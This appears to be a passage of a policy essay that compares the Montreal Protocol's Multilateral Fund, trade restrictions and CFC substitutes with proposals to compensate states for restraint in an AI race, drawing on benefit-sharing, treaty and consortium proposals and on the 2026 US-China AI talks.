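A government that intends to join has an incentive to say that it will not unless it is paid. In the two-country example, suppose the poor country gains 20 from the phase-out, which costs it 15. It would go ahead without payment. But the rich country cannot see how much the poor one gains, so the poor country can claim to gain only 10 and be paid for something it would have done anyway. Economists call this problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts those who need it least because the payer cannot tell them apart from the rest. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* gives the London negotiations as an example of countries that already cooperate trying to design terms that will bring in others. Paying for membership can also cause delay, because a country about to join may wait to see what it is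 offered.

Some of the Fund's money went to countries that had joined without it. Tieszen lists the 25 largest recipients and the tonnage of chemicals the Fund had agreed to help each eliminate. Ten of them, including Mexico, Brazil and Thailand, were already parties before the London meeting, and they account for about 16% of the tonnage. The payments may have made these countries comply faster, but they were not why the countries joined. China and India account for 72%, so the objection matters most for those two.

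Comparing Chinese firms that exported with those that sold only at home offers a way to test this view. A refrigerator maker with customers abroad had a commercial reason to drop CFCs, because countries in the treaty were turning against products that contained them. A grant to such a firm may well have paid for a conversion that would have happened anyway. Firms that sold only in China did not have this reason to switch. If they had been ready to switch anyway, they should have done so without grants, but Zhao and Ortolano's 1999 study of two Chinese industries, which Pfluger cites, suggests that the Fund was the key factor in getting them to switch.

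This evidence concerns what firms did after China had joined, so it bears only indirectly on the government's decision to join. But the treaty limits the whole country's consumption, including that of foam makers who never exported anything. Without the Fund, the government would have had to force those firms to change at their own expense or pay for the change itself. The behavior of the domestic industries indicates that China did not invent this cost for the negotiations. The evidence on foam makers does not rule out that China would have accepted the cost anyway for the sake of its exporters.

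Most CFC users in India sold at home, so the same reasoning applies to a larger part of the industry there, and the claim that India would have phased out CFCs without payment is weaker. But India had planned to expand its CFC production, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that by 1992 its potential market was shrinking as more countries joined the treaty and could no longer trade with it.

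## The view that trade restrictions and cheap substitutes did more

India's shrinking export market suggests another explanation for why the last large countries joined. While governments argued about money, the treaty's trade restrictions were making it more expensive to stay out, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that would make it cheaper to join. If both trends went far enough, China and India would eventually have joined without any payment.

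The two-country example shows how this could happen. Giving up CFCs costs the poor country 15 and benefits it by 10, so it needs a payment of 5 to join the treaty. If staying out would cost it 4 in lost trade, it loses 5 by joining and 4 by staying out, so a payment of 1 makes up the difference. If a cheaper substitute then cuts the cost of giving up CFCs from 15 to 13, the country loses only 3 by joining and needs no payment.

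### How the trade restrictions worked

The 1987 treaty phased in the restrictions. From 1990, parties could no longer import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and limits on exports to those countries followed in 1993. The parties also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing them from outsiders, although a party that objected to the list could ignore it. Later they were to consider extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, which could have covered electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. An outsider could avoid the import bans by showing that it already kept to the treaty's limits.

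The import ban hurt countries outside the treaty that sold the chemicals, and the export limits hurt those that bought them. The product ban threatened manufacturers such as China's refrigerator exporters. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, also wanted the restrictions to deny outsiders a competitive advantage and keep CFC factories from moving to their territory, according to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a statistical study of environmental treaties. Without the restrictions, a company could have closed a plant in Delaware, opened another in a country outside the treaty and shipped the same chemicals back.

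The pressure grows as more countries join. Suppose the poor country in the example sells refrigerators to ten other countries, and each market is worth 0.5 to it.

| Trading partners inside the treaty | Trade lost by staying out | Payment needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |

When a treaty restricts trade with non-members, each country that joins makes staying out worse for the rest, so one country's decision can lead another to join. Membership could grow slowly for some years and then very fast, as it did for the Montreal Protocol when more than 40 countries joined in the third year after the London meeting. Some trading partners matter more than others, though. The United States, Japan and Western Europe had signed in 1987, so a refrigerator exporter outside the treaty stood to lose its richest customers from the start.

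DeSombre argues that trade restrictions give a country that imports its CFCs an obvious reason to join only if it cannot buy them from another country outside the treaty. China and India had sixteen CFC factories between them and could have supplied a rival trading bloc. She concludes that the restrictions would not have been enough to bring in the countries that made the chemicals. This is a serious problem for the rival view, which accounts for small importers better than for China and India, the two countries whose membership mattered most.

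But a rival bloc would have been fragile. When China joined in June 1991, importers outside the treaty lost their largest potential supplier, and India lost its most important potential partner. If money brought China in, it also increased the trade pressure on India a year later.

This pressure is hard to measure because it was mostly still a threat. China and India joined before the export limits took effect in 1993, so no trade figures show what they would have lost. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) calls the restrictions a "significant incentive". *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on how states might coordinate spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, makes the same claim. Neither tests the claim against what particular governments did.

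### Substitutes came after the rules

DeSombre rejects the common assumption that the treaty was easy to agree because substitutes were already available in 1987. Du Pont had found other propellants for spray cans in the 1970s, under pressure from consumers, but it stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s. It resumed in 1986, after governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer and begun to negotiate limits. That year the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American industry group, said it expected no fully satisfactory alternatives in the foreseeable future.

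DeSombre argues that all the evidence suggests the companies really had stopped the work, and so rejects the idea that they were hiding their progress to delay regulation.

Companies moved quickly to replace CFCs once the treaty existed. In 1988 AT&T and Du Pont announced competitively priced substitutes for use in electronics, food packaging and some other applications, and more substitutes followed in the early 1990s. Many substitutes still sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. Developing such expensive products made sense only because the treaty would oblige customers to replace CFCs.

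Taxes then narrowed the difference in price. From 1990 the United States taxed CFC-11 at $1.37 a pound and planned to raise the tax to $2.65 by 1993. At that rate, a pound that had cost 50 cents in 1987 would cost $3.15, slightly more than the $3 forecast for its substitute in 1994. By 1995 the tax had reached $5.35. Most industrial countries gave up the chemicals earlier than the treaty required, and some writers credit the taxes more than the treaty for this. DeSombre replies that the United States would probably not have had such a tax without the treaty.

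The substitutes were therefore cheap mainly in comparison with CFCs, which governments had made expensive. People who could avoid the tax often kept using CFCs. Converting a car's air conditioner to a substitute cost between $200 and $800, so some American garages refilled air conditioners with smuggled CFCs instead. Industry estimates from the mid-1990s put the black market at up to 20% of the CFCs in use.

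The American tax did not change the price of CFCs in China or India, where factories could still make them cheaply. DeSombre reports that the major developing-country producers kept increasing their consumption until their 1999 freeze, and that by then China made 90% of the world's halons. If substitutes had already been better value, China would have had little reason to build more halon plants.

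This evidence is hard to interpret because the Fund itself may have encouraged the expansion. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Executive Committee stopped such grants and also refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995. DeSombre calls the general problem moral hazard, meaning that countries delay steps they would otherwise have taken because they can persuade somebody else to pay.

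The prospect of substitutes could still have influenced China and India in 1991 and 1992. The treaty already required industrial countries to stop using CFCs by 2000, and their companies were working on replacements. A new CFC factory might have had only a few years of foreign sales, however cheap its product was. But this would have been a stronger reason for a government to stop exporting CFCs than to stop using them at home.

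### Why producers came to want a ban

During the Montreal negotiations, Du Pont and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy joined the call for international limits. DeSombre's explanation is that stricter laws looked inevitable in the United States, and American companies would have had to give up CFCs while foreign competitors went on selling them. A treaty would put those competitors under the same limits and create foreign customers for any company with a substitute to sell.

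Producers also had less reason to defend CFCs than before. CFCs had come off patent by the late 1980s and no longer earned Du Pont large profits, according to Inside Climate News. Suppose a producer keeps 10% of the price as profit. It earns 5 cents on a pound of CFC-11 at 50 cents, and 30 cents on a pound of the substitute at $3. If it switched to the substitute, it could lose five-sixths of its sales by weight and still make the same profit.

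But few customers will pay $3 while somebody else offers CFC-11 for 50 cents. The producer can charge the higher price only if its competitors, including those in other countries, also have to stop selling CFCs. That gave Du Pont an interest in a treaty that had as many members as possible and restricted trade with non-members. It also helped that the industry was small. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers, so only a few had to change their minds. By the early 1990s some of the businesses that had lobbied against the treaty were asking governments to strengthen it.

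The Fund added to this market. DeSombre notes that much of its money goes to companies in industrial countries for equipment, chemicals and expertise. A donor government could therefore expect some of its contribution to come back as orders for its own industry, which may have made the payments easier to defend at home.

Industry's change of position better explains why the rich countries agreed to ban CFCs than why China and India did. Chinese and Indian producers did not own the patents on the substitutes, so a ban meant they would lose one business without gaining another.

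### What statistical studies have found

Perhaps neither payments nor penalties changed much, because governments promised only what they already planned to do. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this using countries' cuts in CFC emissions during the late 1980s. They assumed that each country chooses the level of cuts that suits it best, given what the others are doing (economists call this Nash behavior). A richer country should then cut more, as a richer household spends more on most things.

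The data fitted this idea, since cuts rose almost in proportion to national income once the analysis allowed for differences in national tastes. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, a working paper by Sandler and Murdoch on the same question, reports that income and two measures of taste account for most of the variation between countries. The idea is plausible for the United States at least, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts among the nations for which cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if nobody else did.

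The result depends on the emissions data, however, and Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that most of these figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record. These estimates showed larger cuts than the countries had reported to UNEP. He also argued that the estimation method had helped to create the link with income. Estimating a country's missing emissions from its income makes emissions and income move together in the data, whatever the country did.

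Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, disputed this and defended their data as the information policymakers had at the time. That is a fair answer to the complaint that better figures came out later, but a less convincing one to the complaint about income, since governments cannot have responded to a pattern that came from the estimates. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, also disagreed with the 1997 finding. They compared expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had made a real difference. In any case, a study of the late 1980s cannot show what the Fund did, because the Fund began work in 1991.

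Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, studied countries' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol using a probit model, which estimates how a country's characteristics change the probability that it ratifies. Their model also allows countries' decisions to depend on one another, so it can test whether a government is more likely to ratify when its trading partners have.

Beron and colleagues found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners in ratifying, which they would be expected to do if the trade restrictions were driving ratification. They also rejected free riding, where a country stays out and lets others pay to protect the ozone layer, as a reason for not ratifying. They concluded that most nations acted without regard to what the others did.

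This is evidence against the rival view, though perhaps weak evidence. A country's largest trading partner might buy its coffee or oil, which the restrictions did not cover. A better test would use only trade in the controlled chemicals and in products such as refrigerators. Even if the result holds for most countries, it may not hold for China or India.

*Using Trade Provisions* compares 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015, scoring each on 28 kinds of provision that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it. Treaties with more trade restrictions tend to attract more new members after they take effect, and governments amend them more often. This makes it more likely that the ozone restrictions helped, but the study offers no new evidence on the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators may also choose trade restrictions for problems where they expect many countries to join anyway.

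More recent work suggests that better access to trade, like the threat of losing it, can encourage countries to participate. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified the Protocol's amendments faster when they were liberalizing trade. But countries have usually joined the treaty before they ratify an amendment, so this finding does little to explain why China and India joined.

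### Payments and penalties together

DeSombre calls the Fund the element that made universal participation possible, so she does not side with those who credit trade or technology over money. But the title of her article describes the whole case as "remarkably particular", and she gives several reasons to be cautious about copying it. The chemicals were few, almost all man-made and confined to certain industrial uses. Scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly easily. The countries most worried about the ozone layer had also done most of the damage, so they were willing to regulate their own companies. Those companies could also profit from the change.

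DeSombre contrasts ozone depletion with climate change, which comes from many more substances and activities. A similar fund might well fail for a problem without these advantages. She still thinks others could copy or improve on some of them. Her history of substitutes supports this, because the treaty created the market that made the new chemicals worth developing.

Barrett puts more weight on how the treaty changed each country's choices, and in his account it needed both the payments and the trade restrictions. The two-country example shows why it can be a mistake to ask which did more. Here the rich country offers a payment of only 2, and the poor country loses 4 in trade if it stays out and the restrictions apply.

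| What the treaty includes | Result of joining | Result of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0 | Stay out |
| Payment only | −3 | 0 | Stay out |
| Trade restrictions only | −5 | −4 | Stay out |
| Both | −3 | −4 | Join |

The country joins only when the treaty includes both the payment and the trade restrictions, so a historian who imagined removing either one would find that it had been decisive.

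Trade restrictions could make up for what the Fund's payments left out. One objection to applying the example to the real case is that the Fund was supposed to cover the whole extra cost, 15 in the example, which would bring the country in without any trade restrictions. But the Fund paid only the costs its rules accepted, and India also worried about depending on foreign chemicals, a worry that no grant for new machinery would remove.

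The trade restrictions also limited how long a country could hold out for more money. In 1999, Malaysia said it would have to delay its phase-out of CFCs until more funding was available. If a fund isn't backed by penalties, countries have an incentive to make this kind of demand at every replenishment. *Who will win the ozone game?* identifies the ten-year delay as a source of instability in the agreement and works out when payments and sanctions can keep countries cooperating. Even Pfluger, who thinks the payments mattered most, doubts that other treaties can follow the Montreal model unless they balance payments with a threat of sanctions.

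### What could separate the effects

Statistics alone cannot show why China and India joined the Protocol. The most direct evidence would be their cabinet papers from 1990 to 1992, especially any that estimated the exports at risk and the grants on offer. If officials had concluded that joining was worthwhile without the grants, that would be strong evidence against the view that the payments persuaded them.

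Comparing when countries joined could help show whether trade or money mattered more. If trade was the main reason, countries that sold refrigerators abroad or imported their CFCs should have joined first, and many should have joined just before a restriction took effect. If money was the main reason, the countries with the most to convert should have waited for firm promises of funding. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) provides a way to study this timing. It models ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join, and uses the dates to estimate whether one country's entry speeds up or delays the others. *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Sanches, 2024) takes a similar approach to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020 and also allows countries to leave.

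If trade restrictions pushed countries to join the Protocol, each country that joined should have led others to join sooner. But the dates they joined would look much the same if governments were imitating their neighbors, or joining because a bigger market had made substitutes cheaper. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how much each country stood to lose from the restrictions themselves.

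Evidence from countries that faced only one of the two incentives would also help. Singapore consumed too much of the ozone-depleting chemicals per head to receive money from the Fund, yet it had joined by March 1990. Its case shows that a country could join with no prospect of payment, although as a small trading state Singapore was unusually exposed to trade restrictions.

The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, comes closer to testing payments without penalties. Its ban on trade with countries that have not joined does not start until 2033, while the Fund could help developing countries well before that. China and India both accepted the amendment in 2021. This suggests that a distant trade threat can be enough to persuade countries to join when money is available, though by then both had belonged to the Protocol for about thirty years and had much more experience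 of replacing chemicals than when they first joined.

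## Proposals to compensate states in an AI race

The Fund paid developing countries because they had agreed to give something up. Most proposals to share the gains from AI would help states that never had an AI industry and require little or nothing in return. A few would reward states for following safety rules or stopping their own AI work, but these are vague about what the states would receive.

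### Aid to states that never competed

Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became extraordinarily large. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) cites it as an example of distributing AI's benefits deliberately instead of leaving that to markets. Companies would pay, and the recipients would not have to do anything in exchange.

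The moral case for such transfers is that everyone is entitled to them. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that "the benefits of advanced technology belong to the world", including people who contributed nothing to its invention. One of their five arguments is that the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science, and that technology is often the best practical way to meet basic needs. They concede that this argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and that it leaves unclear whether governments or companies must share the benefits. Their other arguments, such as the one that inventors draw on knowledge built up by the whole world, are meant to address these weaknesses.

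This kind of entitlement is an awkward basis for rewarding states for restraint. If a farmer in Malawi has a claim to benefit from AI simply because she is human, it is hard to see why she should lose it because her government broke a treaty. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not propose such a penalty. They leave the practical design to others, but expect it to combine several methods, including openly published research and free services.

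The UN Secretary-General's call for a global AI fund is also a proposal for aid. According to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), he has sent the General Assembly a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Voluntary financing would differ greatly from the Multilateral Fund, which assigned each donor a share.

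*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests an organization called the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would pool money from member states and development programmes, buy or build AI systems, and distribute them to societies that could not afford to develop their own. The paper adds, "more speculatively", that the Collaborative might reduce instability as states compete over AI. Reducing instability is closer to the purpose of a side payment, but a state would not have to stop competing to benefit from the Collaborative.

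These proposals would pay for different things than the Fund does. The Fund covers incremental costs, and a country with no AI developers would have almost none to claim. Benefit sharing would instead give that country part of what others gain, and that amount has no natural limit.

### What states would receive

The fullest catalogue of options is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and identifies three motives for it: helping poorer countries grow, letting them shape their own technology, and serving the foreign policy of leading states. The benefits could take three forms.

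- Resources for developing AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.
- Access to finished systems, through applications, paid connections to a company's model, or models that anyone can download.
- Money, from company profits or taxes. This could arrive as cash, as shares in AI companies or through a global development fund.

If compensation is meant to slow a race, its form matters, because a state that receives chips and training methods for stopping has what it needs to start again. Dennis and colleagues warn that some kinds of sharing could spread dangerous capabilities or sharpen competition. The Fund had an easier choice because the equipment it bought for a refrigerator factory was meant for production without CFCs. The nearest equivalent in AI would be access to a finished system on somebody else's computers, where the provider can monitor it and switch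 it off.

Dennis and colleagues also ask whether any of this is necessary, since markets may deliver many of the benefits unaided. Software spreads more easily than machinery, and people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But people without computers or reliable internet gain less, and Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with AI applications for health or education, which carry little risk. They think the more ambitious schemes need a forum where recipients can negotiate, possibly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

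### Payment in return for restraint

A benefit is payment for restraint, rather than aid, if a state would lose it by resuming the work it had promised to stop. Dennis and colleagues suggest this kind of condition when they propose tying access to benefits to compliance with safety protocols. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American policy, is mainly about this idea. It argues that the US government should consider offering other states money, or monitored access to private models, to secure agreements that would leave every participant better off.

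Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the five main problems with benefit sharing, since a powerful state could use conditions to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. They observe that people who care about self-determination will see this as a defect, while people pursuing geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage. A treaty could limit this leverage but not remove it, because anyone who pays for restraint needs some way to stop paying.

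Draft AI treaties describe the restraint they require in more detail than the benefits they offer. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Its Article VII requires parties to cooperate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world but, much like the promise of aid in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, does not specify a sum, a payer or a date.

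Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and drafted their own. Under their conditional treaty, developers training models above a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits, and governments would have to pause any project the auditors judged too dangerous. They consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, but the provisions they recommend include neither a payment nor a trade measure. They say the treaty needs the United States and China to be effective, but expect benefit sharing to attract mainly "states not at the forefront of AI development". Their main evidence that benefit sharing might appeal to a leading state is a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that such states want customers abroad.

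*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most demanding proposal, a single secure institution with a world monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work.) Members would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and order cloud companies to block them. In return, they would share what the consortium produced. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific results such as medical discoveries first, because these cost almost nothing to share with another country. If the consortium later built general systems safely, members would also divide the economic gains. The paper does not explain how they would divide them, and it sets aside whether governments could be persuaded to agree.

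Some proposals would compensate states for joining one side of the race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a project led by the United States with its allies and private companies. Allies would contribute money, chips, data, energy and talent, and might receive a share of the benefits and a say in decisions. One stated advantage is that the project could gain a clear lead over a state-run Chinese project. An ally such as Britain might well give up a separate national effort to take part, but the project would also give China more reason to hurry.

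| Proposal | Who would provide the benefits | What recipients would have to do | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies | Nothing | Mainly states that never competed |
| UN fund | Voluntary donors | Nothing comparable to stopping | States that never competed |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Members and development programmes | Nothing comparable to stopping | States that never competed |
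| Conditional benefit sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Leading states | Follow safety rules | States that never competed, and some trailing ones |
| Compute-cap treaty (Miotti and Wasil) | Unspecified | Keep training runs under the cap | All three kinds, in principle |
| MAGIC | The joint institution | Ban advanced AI outside it | Trailing states, and rivals willing to merge their efforts |
| American-led allied project | The United States and its partners | Contribute resources | Trailing states that are allies |

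None of these proposals describes one leading state paying a near-equal rival to stop. Those that include such a rival would have both states accept the same limits or work in the same institution.

### A share of the wealth

People who favor compensation argue from the size of the expected gains. If AI makes the leading economy several times larger, sharing even a modest part of the increase could leave the countries that lose the race far richer than they are today, though not as well off as if they had won.

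An example with invented numbers shows how large the share would have to be. Suppose the winner's national income rises to 1,000 and the loser's stays at 100. If both race, there is a 10% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. If one state stops, the other can take its time and no accident happens.

| State asked to stop | Its chance of winning | Expected income if it races | Least it would accept for stopping | Most the leader would pay |
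|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing state | 10% | 171 | 71 | 181 |
| Near-equal rival | 50% | 495 | 395 | 505 |

A trailing state that stays in the race has a 10% chance of 1,000 and a 90% chance of 100, which is worth 190, or 171 after accounting for the risk of an accident. If it stops, it keeps its income of 100, so a payment of 71, about 8% of the leader's gain of 900, is enough to persuade it. The near-equal rival needs 395, or 44% of that gain. A state that never competed needs no payment because it is not in the race.

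The difference between the most the leader would pay and the least the other state would accept is 110 in both rows, and all of it comes from avoiding the accident. Without that danger, the leader would gain exactly what the other state gave up, so no payment could leave both better off. By 1990, nobody seriously disputed that the ozone bargain offered a large joint gain, but a payment in an AI race depends on both governments believing that the race itself is dangerous.

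The example counts only income and assumes that the leader keeps its promise. Supporters of payment can still argue that even a smaller sum would weaken a government's reasons for rushing.

### A share of control

Others think that a state left out of decisions about AI has lost something that income doesn't replace. Few proposals say outright that money could never be enough, but several treat influence as a separate good, and some give it priority. Dennis and colleagues describe a future in which most countries rely on foreign AI for growth and public services but have little say in how it develops. People with this worry want those countries to have the means to shape the technology, which payments don't provide.

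Hausenloy and colleagues call inclusive membership a core incentive for joining MAGIC, because states that would otherwise be "sidelined in a technology race" could influence how AI develops. The World Internet Conference report, written by a largely Chinese group with foreign contributors, calls for representation of all countries in a system centered on the United Nations. It also criticizes states that seek strategic advantage through export controls. On this view, a share of control lets a government help set the rules rather than rely on the generosity of those who do.

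Sharing control has disadvantages for the state that gives it up. The plan for an American-led project counts joint decision-making among the drawbacks of including allies, along with benefit sharing and security risks. The MAGIC proposal acknowledges a similar difficulty, that opening the institution to everyone may conflict with keeping its research secret. It suggests broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced work. Many members would therefore receive benefits and greater safety but no access to the research, and so would have less of the influence that was supposed to attract them.

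Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue only for a right to material benefit, which they distinguish from a right to a say in how people govern the technology, although they think the second right is probably justified too. The Multilateral Fund offered a little of both, but developing countries' seats on its committee gave them control over the money and not over the companies that owned the substitutes. Recipients of an AI fund with the same committee could control the compensation without having any influence over the AI.

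### How writers on AI have used the ozone treaty

None of these proposals appears to take the Multilateral Fund as its template. MAGIC does cite the Montreal Protocol, but as evidence that governments have restricted dangerous technologies before. Its other examples are the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the agreement that eased poor countries' access to medicines. In the ozone case, it focuses on the switch from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons, which it calls safer. The hope is that banning today's AI methods would similarly make room for designs whose limits people can predict.

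The comparison is partly reasonable, since chemical companies also developed most of their substitutes after the treaty had created a market for them. But chemists had a fairly clear idea of what a substitute for CFCs had to do, whereas MAGIC acknowledges that it lacks substantial evidence for safer AI designs and describes them as a theoretical possibility. It also omits a warning from the CFC case, where one group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, later needed a treaty amendment of their own.

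Proposals for AI resemble the ozone treaty's penalties more than its payments. MAGIC's members would withhold advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, from countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. Under a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, which Scholefield and colleagues summarize, an international body would certify countries that meet its safety standards. To stay certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This requirement is very close to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions on non-parties, although Scholefield and colleagues compare it to the European Union's AI law.

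The World Internet Conference report examines nuclear safety, climate, trade, public health, aviation and shipping as possible models. It leaves out ozone, and the "Montreal Convention" in its table is a treaty on airline liability, not the Montreal Protocol.

### Where governments stand

The United States and China agreed in late September 2026 to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The US government calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

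Neither government has announced any compensation for falling behind or slowing down. The same summit produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom, but the cuts apply to non-sensitive goods, and the announcement did not tie them to restraint in AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China listed the dialogue, the channel and the tariff arrangement among eight points of consensus.

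The two governments also seem far from negotiating a payment. President Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes China much more like the near-equal rival in the example than like the China of 1989.

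American officials have described the talks as a way to manage the dangers of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could address uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a November speech, he also said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing test methods might make both countries' systems safer, but it would not compensate anyone for losing the race.

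China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Trump opposed global AI regulation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, while President Xi asked for closer coordination on safety risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of the two leaders' meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the round of AI talks planned for November had taken place by then.

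The United States has meanwhile further restricted access to computing power. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Remote access is one of the easier benefits for a leading state to share, because the state can monitor how it is used and cut it off.

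## Whether the loss can be priced and replaced

Companies sell remote access to chips by the hour, so a government that lost this access could estimate the cost of replacing it. The cost of dropping out of an AI race is much harder to estimate. Pfluger concludes that other environmental treaties probably can't follow the ozone model unless their side payments are clearly defined and feasible. The Fund met this condition by paying for things an engineer could check, such as new machinery.

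### The Fund's method applied to AI

Suppose a trailing state agrees to close its most advanced AI laboratories and applies for compensation under the Fund's rules. Its officials would then have to set a baseline, list the extra costs, subtract any savings and agree on a sum.

For a refrigerator factory, the baseline is continuing to use CFCs, and the cost of that is in its accounts. A state's baseline includes income from AI that nobody has built yet, and it depends on whether the state would have won the race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states' incentives may depend heavily on the gap between the leader and the next state. The paper assumes that the signatories hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits of unrestricted AI, expecting it to raise growth substantially and for a long time. Governments bargaining over compensation would have reason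 to disagree about those benefits, because a higher forecast favors the recipient at the payer's expense.

A state that simply loses the race has complied with no treaty, so its incremental cost is zero, however much it has lost.

Some of the extra costs of stopping are easy to list. Unused data centres, new careers for researchers and subscriptions to foreign systems all match items in UNEP's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs*. Under the list, evaluators should also consider whether old plant could do other work, as many data centres could. They should consider how to avoid deindustrialization and lost export revenue too, but the list doesn't include either among the costs the Fund pays.

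An AI fund would also need a cut-off date, so that nobody built data centres in order to be paid for closing them. Capital spending by the four largest American builders has nearly tripled in two years (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). A cut-off two years in the past would therefore exclude much of what now exists, while a future date would encourage a rush to build before it.

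Savings are open to dispute too. The state clearly saves the money it would have spent on training runs. But UNEP also tells evaluators to count "savings or benefits" at the strategic level, case by case. A payer could argue that the state benefits from avoiding an accident and from medicines that the winner's AI discovers. If evaluators accepted this, the deductions could cancel the whole grant.

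Here is the calculation for a state with a national income of $3 trillion a year.

| Item (all figures invented) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Data centres with no other use | $10 billion |
| Retraining and pensions | $1 billion |
| Access to foreign AI, $2 billion a year for five years | $10 billion |
| Savings on cancelled training runs | −$15 billion |
| **Grant** | **$6 billion** |

The grant leaves out the growth the state has given up. If its own AI would have made the economy 1% larger, the state forgoes $30 billion a year, or $1.35 trillion a year if the figure is 45%. Economists have published estimates at both ends of this range.

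The Fund's committee can accept costs not on its list once somebody has identified and quantified them, but quantifying lost growth would require agreeing on a forecast. Even pricing a change of chemicals takes time. When the parties decided to limit hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, they gave the committee two years to write the cost guidelines, according to UNEP, although the Fund had been paying for conversions for 25 years.

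### Why AI spending does not measure the loss

The Fund has granted about $4.5 billion since 1991. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, and their October forecasts still totaled $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, or about $2.3 billion a day, so every two days they spent about as much as the Fund has granted in 35 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the year's total for five companies at $828 billion.

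These figures show how small the Fund is beside the AI industry, but they are a poor measure of what a loser forgoes, because a state that stops racing no longer has to spend the money. The Fund's accounts would record the unspent money as a saving.

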